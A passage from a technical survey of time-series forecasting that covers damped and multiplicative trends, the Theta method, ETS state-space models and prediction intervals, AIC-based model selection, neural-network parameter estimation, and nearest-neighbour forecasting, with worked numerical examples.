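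To renormalise multiplicative indices, the forecaster divides each index by their average and multiplies the level and the trend by that average. Two earlier sets of renormalisation equations for this method gave forecasts that differed from each other and from those of the standard equations. Archibald and Koehler resolved this in 2003 with a correction that leaves the forecasts unchanged. The forecaster can keep it as a running total and apply it at any time. They also tried the additive method on 401 monthly series from the M-competition. In 12 of these, the components were off by more than 5% without renormalisation. Renormalisation therefore matters mainly to people who use the components themselves, for example to report seasonally adjusted sales.

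### Damped trends

At long horizons, a straight-line trend tends to push the forecast too far in the direction of the latest movement. The trend estimate comes from recent changes in the level, which combine lasting growth with luck, and the forecast multiplies the whole estimate by the horizon $h$. If luck contributed 1 unit a month, the forecast for a year ahead is 12 units off. Growth also ends eventually, and a straight-line forecast doesn't account for this.

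Everette Gardner met the problem in the 1980s as the US Navy's director of operations analysis, when forecasts of demand for repair parts were too high and left the Navy with excess stock. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping parameter $\phi$ to Holt's method, normally between 0 and 1, that shrinks the trend at every step:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \ell_T + (\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_T$$

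The damped trend method replaces $b_{t-1}$ with $\phi\,b_{t-1}$ in the level and trend equations. With a level of 100, a trend of 2 and $\phi = 0.9$, the forecast rises by 1.8 in the first step, 1.62 in the second, and so on. Over twelve steps, the sum $\phi + \phi^2 + \cdots + \phi^{12}$ is 6.46, which gives a forecast of 112.9. As the number of steps grows, the sum approaches $\phi/(1-\phi)$, which is 9 here.

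| Steps ahead | Straight line | Damped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 101.8 |
| 6 | 112 | 108.4 |
| 12 | 124 | 112.9 |
| 24 | 148 | 116.6 |
| Limit | none | 118 |

When $\phi$ is 0, the method is simple smoothing, and when it is 1, it is Holt's method. When $\phi$ is above 1, the trend accelerates, which Gardner and McKenzie considered dangerous in an automatic system.

The limit of 9 is also the average number of further periods a trend lasts if it survives each period with probability 0.9 and is otherwise replaced by a new trend that is zero on average. Under this model, the expected growth $i$ periods ahead is $0.9^i$ times the present trend, which is exactly the damped step. *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) uses the average run of a trend as a guide to risk. At $\phi = 0.5$ the average run is one period, and below that a forecaster might as well use simple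 smoothing.

Gardner and McKenzie compared the damped and straight-line versions on the 1,001 series of the M-competition, after removing seasonality. The mean absolute percentage error over all horizons was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% without. The difference was small one step ahead (8.3% against 8.7%) and larger 18 steps ahead (21.7% against 24.8%). In a subset of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped the trend in only about a fifth of those, and the two versions were about equally accurate. It damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, where trends were more erratic, and damping improved the forecasts for these series.

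Starting values mattered more for the straight-line method than for simple smoothing. In the original competition its error was 22.9% instead of 18.1%, and 48.3% at 18 steps ahead. Gardner and McKenzie attribute the difference to the organisers' starting values, which often produced negative forecasts early in the history and distorted the fitted parameters.

In a 1990 study of a real inventory system, Gardner found that the damped trend would allow a 7% smaller investment in stock than simple smoothing, a saving of $30 million. The straight-line trend consistently overestimated demand. Gardner accepts that damping may produce forecasts that are too low when a strong trend persists. Lewandowski's FORSYS, a German-designed commercial system of the time, damped the trend in every series, and its long-range forecasts fell well below the outcomes when the trend was strong.

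### Trends that grow by a percentage

Some series grow by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Holt's memorandum, reprinted as Holt (2004), already covered such multiplicative trends, but the form in general use is the one Pegels published in 1969. It replaces the trend $b$ with a growth ratio $r$, which the forecaster updates by smoothing the ratio of each level to the one before. James Taylor added damping in 2003. In the table, $\phi_h$ stands for $\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h$, and the numbers are for a level of 100, a trend of 2 or a ratio of 1.02, and $\phi = 0.9$.

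| Trend | Forecast without season | 12 steps ahead | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\ell_T$ | 100 | 100 |
| Additive | $\ell_T + h\,b_T$ | 124 | none |
| Damped additive | $\ell_T + \phi_h\,b_T$ | 112.9 | 118 |
| Multiplicative | $\ell_T\,r_T^{\,h}$ | 126.8 | none |
| Damped multiplicative | $\ell_T\,r_T^{\,\phi_h}$ | 113.6 | 119.5 |

Each form also has a version with additive seasonality, which adds a seasonal amount to the forecast, and one with multiplicative seasonality, which multiplies the forecast by a seasonal index. That makes fifteen methods. Gardner and McKenzie (1989), in *Seasonal Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trends*, worked out the damped additive trend for both kinds of seasonality.

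At 2% growth per period, additive and multiplicative trends stay close over twelve periods, but at 10% they diverge quickly. From a level of 100, an additive trend of 10 per period reaches 220 after twelve periods, while a multiplicative trend with a ratio of 1.1 reaches 314. Taylor's damped multiplicative trend removes much of the risk of such rapid growth because its forecasts also level off, though they can still curve upwards at first.

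### The Theta method

*The theta model* (Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos, 2000) introduced a method that looks quite different from exponential smoothing and drew attention by winning the M3 competition of 2000. The method multiplies the second differences of a series, which are the changes in its changes, by a coefficient $\theta$. This produces a new series, called a theta line, with the same mean and slope as the original but different curvature. Setting $\theta = 0$ removes the curvature and leaves a straight line fitted to the data, while $\theta = 2$ doubles the curvature. The usual version extends the straight line, forecasts the $\theta = 2$ line by simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts. If the series is seasonal, the forecaster removes the seasonality first and restores it at the end.

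For the series 10, 12, 11, 15, the fitted line is 9.9, 11.3, 12.7, 14.1, with a slope of 1.4. The doubled line is twice the data minus the fitted line, or 10.1, 12.7, 9.3, 15.9. Smoothing it with $\alpha = 0.5$, starting from its first value, gives a forecast of 13.1 for every future period. The fitted line reaches 15.5 in the next period and 16.9 in the one after. The Theta forecasts are the averages of the two, 14.3 and 15.0.

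Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, found the original description, with its pages of algebra, hard to follow, and showed that the forecasts are those of simple smoothing with drift. In that method the level also rises by a fixed amount $d$ each period:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+d), \qquad \hat{y}_{T+h} = \ell_T + h\,d$$

The two agree when $d$ is half the slope of the fitted line. The reason is that smoothing the difference between two series gives the same result as smoothing each and subtracting. Smoothing the doubled line therefore gives twice the ordinary smoothed level of the data, which we can call $S_T$, minus the smoothed value of the straight line. After a long history, a smoothed line with slope $b$ trails the line itself by $b(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Averaging with the extended line then gives

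$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = S_T + \frac{b}{2}\left(h + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)$$

In smoothing with drift, each update adds $(1-\alpha)d$ to the level and keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of what earlier updates added, so the level settles at $d(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ above $S_T$. Setting $d = b/2$ and adding $h\,d$ gives the same formula. In the short example, the level starts at 10 with a drift of 0.7 and ends at 13.6, so the forecasts are again 14.3 and 15.0.

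The equivalence does not explain why half the slope should be a good choice. Gardner wrote in 2006 that nobody knew, and that it was also unclear when a fixed drift is preferable to a smoothed trend. At moderate horizons, halving the slope has a similar effect to damping the trend. From a level of 100 with a fitted slope of 2, the Theta forecast twelve steps ahead is 112, close to the damped-trend forecast of 112.9. But the Theta forecast never levels off, and at 24 steps it is 124, compared with 116.6 for the damped trend. The fitted line also gives old growth as much weight as recent growth. On a set of telecommunications series, Gardner and Diaz-Saiz found Theta much less accurate than the damped trend.

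### Where these methods fail

A sudden shift in level distorts the forecasts of every method with a smoothed trend, because part of the jump is counted as growth. Suppose a series has been steady at 100 and moves permanently to 150. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, Holt's method has a level of 140 and a trend of 7 after two periods at the new value, so it forecasts 224 for 12 periods ahead. Damping with $\phi = 0.9$ reduces this to 182, which is still far too high.

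A single extreme value does similar damage. Goodwin describes a remedy by Gelper, Fried and Croux. If sales are 700 when the forecast was 400, and the errors usually have a standard deviation of 30, their method treats the value as an outlier and replaces it with the forecast plus two standard deviations, 460. It was more accurate than ordinary Holt-Winters on series with outliers and also did well on series without them. However, replacing outliers slows the response to a real shift. For a disruption a company knows is coming, such as a price change, Williams and Miller recommend adding the expected effect to the forecast equation and letting the updates run as usual. Gardner notes that this is more accurate than correcting the forecasts afterwards, if the disruption goes roughly as planned.

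The seasonal pattern can change, for instance when a shop's customers start buying Christmas presents in November. The method adapts slowly because it revises each seasonal index only once a year. With $\gamma = 0.3$, an index moves 30% of the way to its new value after one year, 51% after two and 66% after three. A larger $\gamma$ speeds this up, but it also makes one unusual November distort the next November's forecast more.

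Series recorded every hour or half-hour usually have several cycles. Electricity demand, for example, varies over the day, the week and the year. With half-hourly data and a cycle of 48 periods, Holt-Winters gives Sunday the same shape as Monday. A cycle of 336 periods covers the week but updates each index only once a week, and a yearly cycle would need 17,520 indices. Taylor instead added a second seasonal equation, so that one set of indices follows the day and another the week. Taylor also corrected for errors that tended to repeat from one half-hour to the next. The forecasts were better than those of standard Holt-Winters and of an ARIMA model with two seasonal cycles. A later version added a third equation for the year. Goodwin reports that, for forecasts up to a day ahead, this version was more accurate than those with fewer cycles and about as accurate as a more complex model built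 for the same three cycles.

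## The statistical models behind exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing, as described so far, gives a single number for each future period, with no range around it. To calculate a range, a forecaster needs a statistical model of how chance produces the series. Into the 1980s, only some versions of exponential smoothing had such a model, and critics faulted the whole family for this. Gardner recalls that many people thought forecasters should disregard the method because it was either an ad hoc procedure with no statistical rationale or a special case of ARIMA.

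Muth's random walk with noise gave simple smoothing a rationale. The model has two sources of randomness, the steps of the level and the noise around it. Extending this approach to trends and seasons led to complicated models, and researchers never found one that handled multiplicative seasonality.

### One source of error

Snyder (1988), in *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing*, used a single random term for everything. For simple smoothing the model is

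$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_t$ are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Forecasters usually assume that they follow a normal distribution. The whole error appears in this period's value, and a fraction $\alpha$ of it stays in the level for good. If the level is 500, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the error is 30, sales are 530 and the new level is 506.

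Statisticians call this a state-space model because one equation describes the observations and another describes a hidden state, the level. Replacing $\varepsilon_t$ with $y_t - \ell_{t-1}$ turns the state equation into the error-correction form of simple smoothing, so a forecaster who knows the old level can calculate the new one exactly from $y_t$. In Muth's model, by contrast, the forecaster never learns how much of the 30 was a lasting step and how much was noise.

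If the starting level is wrong, the error is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ each period, so it dies out in the long run for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. Snyder therefore allowed this whole range, whereas Muth's model never leads to an $\alpha$ above 1. A value above 1 suits a series whose changes tend to continue in the same direction. With $\alpha = 1.2$, for example, the correlation between neighbouring changes is 0.19, while in Muth's model it cannot be positive. Snyder argued that economic series with a strong business cycle behave like this, and that companies seldom have enough data to model the cycle itself. Brenner had earlier rejected values above 1 because they amplify the randomness in the data.

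Johnston objected in 2000 that the single-source version of simple smoothing was an estimation procedure, not a model. Snyder and colleagues replied that both it and Muth's version are special cases of a more general state-space model.

Ord, Koehler and Snyder extended the approach to non-linear methods in 1997. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002) covered all the standard methods except the damped multiplicative trend, which later work added. Forecasters could now calculate prediction intervals for these methods, simulate series from them and compare them by likelihood.

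### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

The forecast variance of simple smoothing follows directly from the two equations. The value $h$ periods ahead is the present level, plus the part of each intervening error that stays in the level, plus the error of the final period:

$$y_{T+h} = \ell_T + \alpha(\varepsilon_{T+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{T+h-1}) + \varepsilon_{T+h}$$

The forecast is $\ell_T$, so everything after it is forecast error. The errors are independent, so their variances add up:

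$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\left[1 + (h-1)\alpha^2\right]$$

With normal errors, a 95% prediction interval is the forecast plus or minus $1.96\,\sigma_h$. The course notes *Chapter 8 ETS* fit this model to 58 years of Algerian exports as a percentage of GDP and get $\alpha = 0.84$ and $\sigma^2 = 35.6$. The interval is therefore the forecast plus or minus 11.7 percentage points for the next year and 22.9 for five years ahead.

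In a method with a trend, an error also changes the slope, so its effect grows over time. Let $c_j$ be the share of an error that is still in the series $j$ periods later. Then

$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 + c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_{h-1}^2\right)$$

For simple smoothing, $c_j$ is always $\alpha$. For Holt's method, $c_j$ is $\alpha + \alpha\beta j$, and for the damped trend it is $\alpha + \alpha\beta(\phi + \dots + \phi^j)$. The table shows $\sigma_h$ as a multiple of $\sigma$ for $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\phi = 0.9$.

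| Periods ahead | Simple smoothing | Damped trend | Holt's linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.07 |
| 12 | 1.94 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| 24 | 2.60 | 5.37 | 8.81 |

A common shortcut estimates the $h$-step standard deviation by multiplying the one-step standard deviation by $\sqrt{h}$. Gardner points out that this is correct only for a random walk, where $\alpha$ is 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $h = 12$, the shortcut multiplies by 3.46, but the correct multiple is 1.2. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2001), in *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models*, worked out exact variances for fifteen of the models.

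These formulas assume that the model and its parameters are known, and forecast errors are usually larger than the fitted errors suggest. When Hyndman and colleagues simulated intervals for the M-competition and M3 data, the intervals were too narrow. Gardner expected the exact formulas to give intervals that were too narrow as well, because they assume normal errors. In 1988 he had built wider intervals for the damped trend from the fitted errors, using a probability bound that holds for any distribution. These contained close to the intended share of outcomes on the M-competition data, but Chatfield thought they were sometimes too wide to be useful.

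### Additive and multiplicative errors

The model above has additive errors, whose typical size stays the same when the level changes. For many series it is more natural to think of errors as percentages. The multiplicative version of simple smoothing is

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1}(1 + \varepsilon_t), \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1}(1 + \alpha\,\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is now the error divided by the forecast. Multiplying out the state equation gives $\ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,\ell_{t-1}\varepsilon_t$, and $\ell_{t-1}\varepsilon_t$ is simply $y_t - \ell_{t-1}$. The level therefore moves exactly as before, and with the same $\alpha$ and starting level the point forecasts are identical.

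The intervals differ because the standard deviation of a multiplicative error is proportional to the level. Suppose sales have grown from 100 to 200 and a typical error has always been 5% of the level. The multiplicative model gives an interval of 19.6 either side of the next forecast. An additive model uses one standard deviation for the whole history, perhaps 7.5, which gives an interval of 14.7 either side. This is too narrow now and would have been too wide when sales were 100. With multiplicative seasonality, the width can also change with the season, so a December interval may be wider than a February one.

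In practice the point forecasts also differ a little, because the program fits each version separately. The additive fit minimises squared errors and the multiplicative fit roughly minimises squared percentage errors, so they rarely give the same $\alpha$.

Forecasters label each model ETS, for error, trend and seasonal, with a letter for each component: N for none, A for additive or M for multiplicative. A subscript d marks a damped trend. ETS(A,N,N) is simple smoothing with additive errors, and ETS(M,A,M) is the multiplicative Holt-Winters method with multiplicative errors. The fifteen methods of the previous section each have two error types, which makes thirty models. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, warn that some of them, such as those that combine additive errors with multiplicative seasonality, are numerically unstable because they may divide by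 a number close to zero. If a series contains zeros or negative values, only the six models with no multiplicative component are safe.

ETS models allow at most one seasonal cycle, so automatic ETS cannot model both cycles in a series that has two. *Smooth forecasting with the smooth package in R* (2023) describes software that extends the single-source-of-error model to several cycles and to explanatory variables.

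### Which ETS models are ARIMA models

The complaint that exponential smoothing is a special case of ARIMA is partly right. Subtracting one value from the next in ETS(A,N,N) gives

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \varepsilon_t - (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Muth's random walk with noise follows this same ARIMA model, written ARIMA(0,1,1). The three terms give the number of past values, rounds of differencing and past errors in the model. All linear ETS models with additive errors have an equivalent ARIMA model, according to OTexts' *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS*.

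| Method | ETS model | ARIMA model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | ETS(A,N,N) | ARIMA(0,1,1) |
| Damped trend | ETS(A,A$_d$,N) | ARIMA(1,1,2) |
| Holt's linear trend | ETS(A,A,N) | ARIMA(0,2,2) |

The additive Holt-Winters method also has an unwieldy ARIMA equivalent. For monthly data, after one ordinary and one seasonal round of differencing, the model has thirteen past errors, whose coefficients all depend on just three smoothing parameters. Gardner thinks it unlikely that anyone using the standard procedure for identifying ARIMA models would find most of the seasonal equivalents.

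ETS models with a multiplicative error, trend or season have no ARIMA equivalent. Many ARIMA models also have no ETS equivalent. For example, ARIMA models can describe a stationary series, which keeps returning to a fixed average, but no ETS model can. Neither family is therefore a special case of the other.

Neither ETS nor ARIMA is consistently more accurate. On quarterly cement production, OTexts found that an automatically chosen ARIMA model fitted the training data slightly better, but the ETS model had a lower MASE on the test data (1.05 against 1.15). On the 2,400 monthly series that Häußer used, ARIMA had a slightly lower mean MASE (0.897 against 0.905) and ETS a slightly lower median (0.713 against 0.733).

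### Fitting and choosing a model

The likelihood of a model is the probability, or more exactly the probability density, that it assigns to the observed series. To calculate it, a program runs the smoothing equations through the history with trial values of the parameters and collects the errors. For normal errors, minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

$$L^* = n\log\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n}\varepsilon_t^2\right) + 2\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log|r_t|$$

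where $n$ is the number of observations. With additive errors $r_t$ is 1 and the second sum vanishes, so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising the squared errors. With multiplicative errors $r_t$ is the one-step forecast.

The earlier example used the series 10, 12, 11, 15 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting level of 10. The additive errors were 0, 2, 0 and 4, so $L^*$ is $4\log 20 = 11.98$. Dividing these errors by the forecasts gives multiplicative errors of 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.364, and an $L^*$ of 11.77. The multiplicative model fits slightly better, although both models made the same forecasts, so comparing their forecast errors can't distinguish them.

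The program varies the smoothing parameters and the starting values until $L^*$ is as small as possible. More elaborate models nearly always reach a smaller value, so choosing by likelihood alone would favour needless trends and seasons. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, adds 2 for each estimated quantity. Its corrected version, AICc, adds a further penalty that matters in short series:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

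Here $L$ is the likelihood and $k$ counts the smoothing parameters, the free starting values and the error variance. For the Algerian exports, $k$ is 3 and $-2\log L$ is 440.72. Adding $2k = 6$ gives an AIC of 446.72, and adding the correction of 24/54 gives an AICc of 447.16. Holt's method also estimates a trend parameter and a starting trend, which raises the total penalty from 6.4 to 11.2. It would have to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 8% to have the lower AICc.

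The penalty is much larger for seasonal models. The additive Holt-Winters method for monthly data has seventeen estimated quantities. With three years of data, the AIC penalty is 34 and the small-sample correction adds another 34, for a total of 68, compared with 6.75 for simple smoothing.

Hyndman and Khandakar describe the automatic procedure, which in their account uses the plain AIC:

1. Fit every model that suits the data, estimating the smoothing parameters and starting values of each.
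2. Choose the model with the lowest criterion.
3. Calculate point forecasts from it for as many periods as needed.
4. Calculate prediction intervals from the variance formulas, or simulate many possible futures and read off the percentiles.

They prefer the criterion to choosing by errors on held-back data, because a single series usually has too few held-back values for a reliable choice. Forecasters cannot use the criterion to choose between an ETS and an ARIMA model, because programs calculate the likelihoods of the two families differently. That comparison requires held-back data or a rolling origin.

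### Automatic selection or a damped trend for everything

A forecaster with a thousand series could skip selection, remove any seasonality and fit a damped trend to every series. Gardner compared published results for the two policies. The table shows mean absolute percentage errors over all horizons for the M-competition and sMAPE for M3.

| Series | Damped trend for all | Model chosen by AIC |
|---|---|---|
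| M-competition, 1,001 series | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| M3, 645 yearly | 17.2% | 18.5% |
| M3, 756 quarterly | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| M3, 1,428 monthly | 14.6% | 14.5% |

The damped trend's advantage was largest at long horizons. At 18 months ahead in the M-competition, the selected models had an error of 29.0%, about 7 percentage points higher than the damped trend's. Selection did slightly better than the damped trend at short horizons on the quarterly and monthly M3 series. These results came from separate studies that treated seasonality differently, so the gaps do not measure the effect of selection alone.

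The damped trend is hard to beat partly because simple smoothing and Holt's method are both special cases of it, so fitting it is already a kind of model selection. Fitting can also produce a model anywhere between those two, whereas a selection criterion has to pick one or the other.

Other ways of choosing a method did little better. In 1988 Gardner and McKenzie proposed differencing each series in several ways and choosing the method according to which version had the smallest variance. On the M-competition data, this rule chose a simpler method than the damped trend about 40% of the time and was slightly more accurate than using the damped trend for every series. But when Taylor applied it to the monthly M3 series, it classified some clearly trending series as having no trend because they were noisy. Tashman and Kruk compared the rule with two other selection procedures on 132 series.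 The three often disagreed about the best method, and the damped trend did better on series with strong trends than on the series for which the procedures recommended it.

Collopy and Armstrong built a system of 99 rules that combined four forecasting methods. Gardner compared it with using a damped trend for every series, which was more accurate at every horizon. A later version with 64 rules was slightly better than the damped trend on yearly M3 data and about equal on the rest. In 2005 Gardner concluded that research on selection was "inconclusive" and that a damped trend for every series was still difficult to beat. His conclusion was about selecting a method from one series at a time, and forecasters have since also used large collections of series to learn which method to select.

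### Estimating the parameters with a neural network

Maximum likelihood works well on long series, but many business series are short. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) replaced maximum likelihood with a neural network trained only on simulated series. They drew smoothing parameters at random between 0 and 1, generated series of 11 to 64 values from the additive Holt-Winters model, and trained the network to recover the parameters. The trained network needs no fitting on a new series.

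On new simulated series, the network's mean squared error for $\alpha$ was 0.020, compared with 0.060 for maximum likelihood. For the trend parameter it was 0.043 against 0.162, and for the seasonal parameter 0.026 against 0.134. The comparison favoured the network because the test parameters came from the same distribution as its training parameters, and part of its lower error came from pulling estimates towards the middle of the range. When Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a version to remove this bias, the error for $\alpha$ rose to 0.061, no better than maximum likelihood. The network's advantage in forecasting also shrank as the series grew longer.

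They trained another network to choose between models and tested it on 128,000 simulated series, half of them with a trend. Maximum likelihood followed by AICc found a trend in about 23% of the series that had none, while the network did so in about 2%. The network missed more of the real trends, about 7% compared with 4% for AICc. False trends are especially harmful when the forecast extends them in a straight line, which may help explain why AIC selection was less accurate than the damped trend at long horizons.

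Montero-Manso and Scharth then trained networks to forecast directly, again only on simulated series, and applied them to real data. On the M-competition series the mean absolute percentage error was 17.3%, against 18.6% for maximum likelihood and 17.6% for the best of the five conventional ways of fitting ETS models that Hyndman and colleagues tried. The network used only additive models, and Montero-Manso and Scharth left out two observations that made the percentages unstable. By median error, the network also did better on average than all 21 methods they list from the original competition. But its mean error was higher than the damped trend method's 16.2%. Its simulated series contained no damped trends, and better estimation may not have made up for that.

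On M3, the network's sMAPE was lower than the damped trend's on the yearly series (16.6% against 17.2%) but higher on the quarterly series (9.5% against 9.3%). Montero-Manso and Scharth also trained a version to keep its worst errors small rather than its average error. On the yearly M3 series, this version's largest squared error was about 85% of the largest from maximum likelihood, but its errors were slightly larger on the series that were easy to forecast.

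## Nearest-neighbour forecasting of a single series

The idea of nearest-neighbour (kNN) forecasting dates from 1951. Unlike an ETS model, the method does not fix in advance the form that a level, trend and season can take. Computer scientists call it lazy learning because it does no computation until a forecast is due. It is easy to update, since each new observation adds one more past stretch to search.

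### From a series to a table of examples

Martínez and colleagues, whose R package tsfknn automates the method, describe the history as a table of examples. Each row holds a window of consecutive values, called lags, and the value that came next, called the target. With 132 months of data and windows of twelve months, the first row pairs months 1 to 12 with month 13, the second pairs months 2 to 13 with month 14, and the last of the 120 rows pairs months 120 to 131 with month 132. In general, a series of $T$ values with windows of $d$ lags gives $T-d$ rows.

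To forecast the next value, the program then:

1. takes the latest $d$ values, $q_1,\dots,q_d$, as the query;
2. calculates the distance from the query to the window in every row;
3. picks the $k$ rows with the smallest distances;
4. averages their targets.

The usual distance is the Euclidean one. If row $i$ holds the window $w_{i1},\dots,w_{id}$, its distance from the query is

$$D_i = \sqrt{(w_{i1}-q_1)^2+(w_{i2}-q_2)^2+\dots+(w_{id}-q_d)^2}$$

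The table works out the distances for the Nottingham example, whose query was the year 1930. Temperatures are in degrees Fahrenheit.

| Month | 1930 | Nearest year | Squared difference | Second-nearest year | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 41.6 | 40.8 | 0.64 | 39.3 | 5.29 |
| February | 37.1 | 41.1 | 16.00 | 37.5 | 0.16 |
| March | 41.2 | 42.8 | 2.56 | 38.3 | 8.41 |
| April | 46.9 | 47.3 | 0.16 | 45.5 | 1.96 |
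| May | 51.2 | 50.9 | 0.09 | 53.2 | 4.00 |
| June | 60.4 | 56.4 | 16.00 | 57.7 | 7.29 |
| July | 60.1 | 62.2 | 4.41 | 60.8 | 0.49 |
| August | 61.6 | 60.5 | 1.21 | 58.2 | 11.56 |
| September | 57.0 | 55.4 | 2.56 | 56.4 | 0.36 |
| October | 50.9 | 50.2 | 0.49 | 49.8 | 1.21 |
| November | 43.0 | 43.0 | 0.00 | 44.4 | 1.96 |
| December | 38.8 | 37.3 | 2.25 | 43.6 | 23.04 |
| Total | | | 46.37 | | 65.73 |
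| Next January | ? | 34.8 | | 40.0 | |

The square roots of the totals give distances of 6.81 and 8.11. With weights of one over the squared distance, the two Januaries get 59% and 41% of the weight, and the forecast is 36.95 instead of the plain average of 37.4.

Squaring the differences gives a few months a lot of influence. February and June account for 69% of the nearest year's total, so one unusual month can rule out a year that otherwise matches well. The Euclidean distance also weights last January's temperature as heavily as last December's, although December probably says more about the coming January. The second-nearest year's December was 4.8 degrees warmer than December 1930, and its next January was also the warmer of the two. To give recent months more weight, a forecaster can multiply their squared differences by a larger factor. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor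 Methods in Prediction* (2025) notes that practitioners often choose the distance ad hoc.

### Choosing k

When $k$ is small, the noise in one or two outcomes passes directly into the forecast, but when $k$ is large, the average includes windows that barely resemble the current one. Fit to the history can't be used to choose $k$, because with $k=1$ each past window is its own nearest neighbour and the method reproduces every past target perfectly.

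A common rule of thumb sets $k$ to the square root of the number of examples, which is about 11 for 120 examples. A slower alternative is to try many values and keep the one with the smallest errors on held-back data. By default, tsfknn instead averages separate forecasts made with 3, 5 and 7 neighbours. The result is a weighted average of seven outcomes, with 22.5% of the weight on each of the nearest three, 11.4% on each of the next two and 4.8% on each of the last two. Martínez, Frías Bustamante and colleagues (2017), in *A methodology for applying k-nearest neighbor to time series forecasting*, combined models with different sets of lags in the same way.

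Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, chose $k$ afresh for every forecast. For each candidate $k$, their program leaves out each neighbour in turn and predicts its target $t_j$ from the average of the others. It doesn't have to recalculate the averages, because the error is a simple multiple of the gap between the target and the average $\bar{t}$ of all $k$ targets:

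$$e_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(t_j-\bar{t}\,)$$

The program keeps the $k$ with the smallest mean squared error. For the two Nottingham neighbours, the errors are −5.2 and 5.2, and the mean square is 27.0. If the third-nearest window had been followed by a January value of 38.0, the average would be 37.6, the errors −4.2, 3.6 and 0.6, and the mean square 10.3, so the program would choose three neighbours over two. This criterion favours values of $k$ whose neighbours had similar outcomes, and with so few outcomes the similarity may be due to chance. Ben Taieb and colleagues also describe averaging the forecasts from all the candidate values of $k$, equally or with more weight on those with smaller errors.

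Weighting neighbours by distance makes the choice of $k$ less important, because distant windows receive little weight. A forecaster can even include every window in the history. The formula is undefined when a past window matches the query exactly, because the squared distance is zero. In that case, tsfknn uses only that window's target.

*Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes accepting every window within a fixed distance of the query instead of the $k$ nearest. This helps when the present situation is rare, because the $k$ nearest windows may be far away. If no past window is close enough, the forecaster needs a fallback, such as the naive forecast. The same work requires neighbours to lie a minimum time before the present, a gap called a Theiler window. In a temperature series recorded every ten minutes, the window most like the present is usually the one that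 ended ten minutes ago. It resembles the present only because temperature changes slowly, and it gives little information about how similar weather developed on other days.

### Choosing the lags

For a seasonal series, the window should cover a full cycle. Suppose a shop sells 20 units in the first quarter of every year and 10 in each of the others. At the end of the year, the last two values are 10 and 10. A window of two quarters matches the third and fourth quarters of earlier years, which were followed by sales of 20, but it also matches the second and third quarters, which were followed by sales of 10. A window of four quarters contains 20, 10, 10, 10, which matches only complete calendar years, so the forecast is 20.

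The tsfknn package uses lags 1 to 12 for monthly data and 1 to 4 for quarterly data. For non-seasonal series, it uses the lags with a significant partial autocorrelation. This is the correlation between values a given number of periods apart after removing the influence of the values in between. If no lags are significant, the package uses lags 1 to 5. Partial autocorrelation detects only linear relationships, although nearest-neighbour forecasting does not require linearity. Martínez and colleagues nevertheless found that choosing lags this way works well in practice.

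Longer windows make close matches rarer, because each extra lag removes a row from the table and adds another value on which two stretches have to agree.

### Forecasting several periods ahead

There are several ways to forecast the next twelve months. The recursive method predicts one period ahead, treats the prediction as an observation, and repeats. Errors in the early forecasts carry over into the later ones, and once the horizon exceeds the window length, the window being matched consists entirely of forecasts. The direct method uses a separate model for each horizon and always compares the latest observed window with past ones. The multiple-output method averages, period by period, the full stretches that followed each neighbour.

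In the series 5, 9, 4, 5, 2, 3, 5, with one lag and two neighbours, the latest value is 5, and the two earlier 5s were followed by 9, 4 and by 2, 3. The multiple-output forecast is the average of those two paths, 5.5 and then 3.5. The recursive method also starts with 5.5, but then searches for values close to 5.5, which never occurred in the series. It finds the same two 5s, averages 9 and 2 again, and forecasts 5.5 for every later period. It doesn't use the fact that both paths were at 3 or 4 in the second period.

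In kNN forecasting, direct and multiple-output forecasts are nearly the same. With the same $k$, they average the same outcomes, except that a direct forecast for a short horizon can also use the most recent windows, which don't yet have a full stretch of data after them. They differ more when the program chooses $k$ separately for each horizon. The March forecast may then average three neighbours and the April forecast eight, which can cause breaks in a path that should be smooth. Multiple-output forecasts avoid such breaks but must use the same $k$ for all horizons. As a compromise, a forecaster can split the horizon into blocks, such as four blocks of three months, and make a multiple-output forecast for each.

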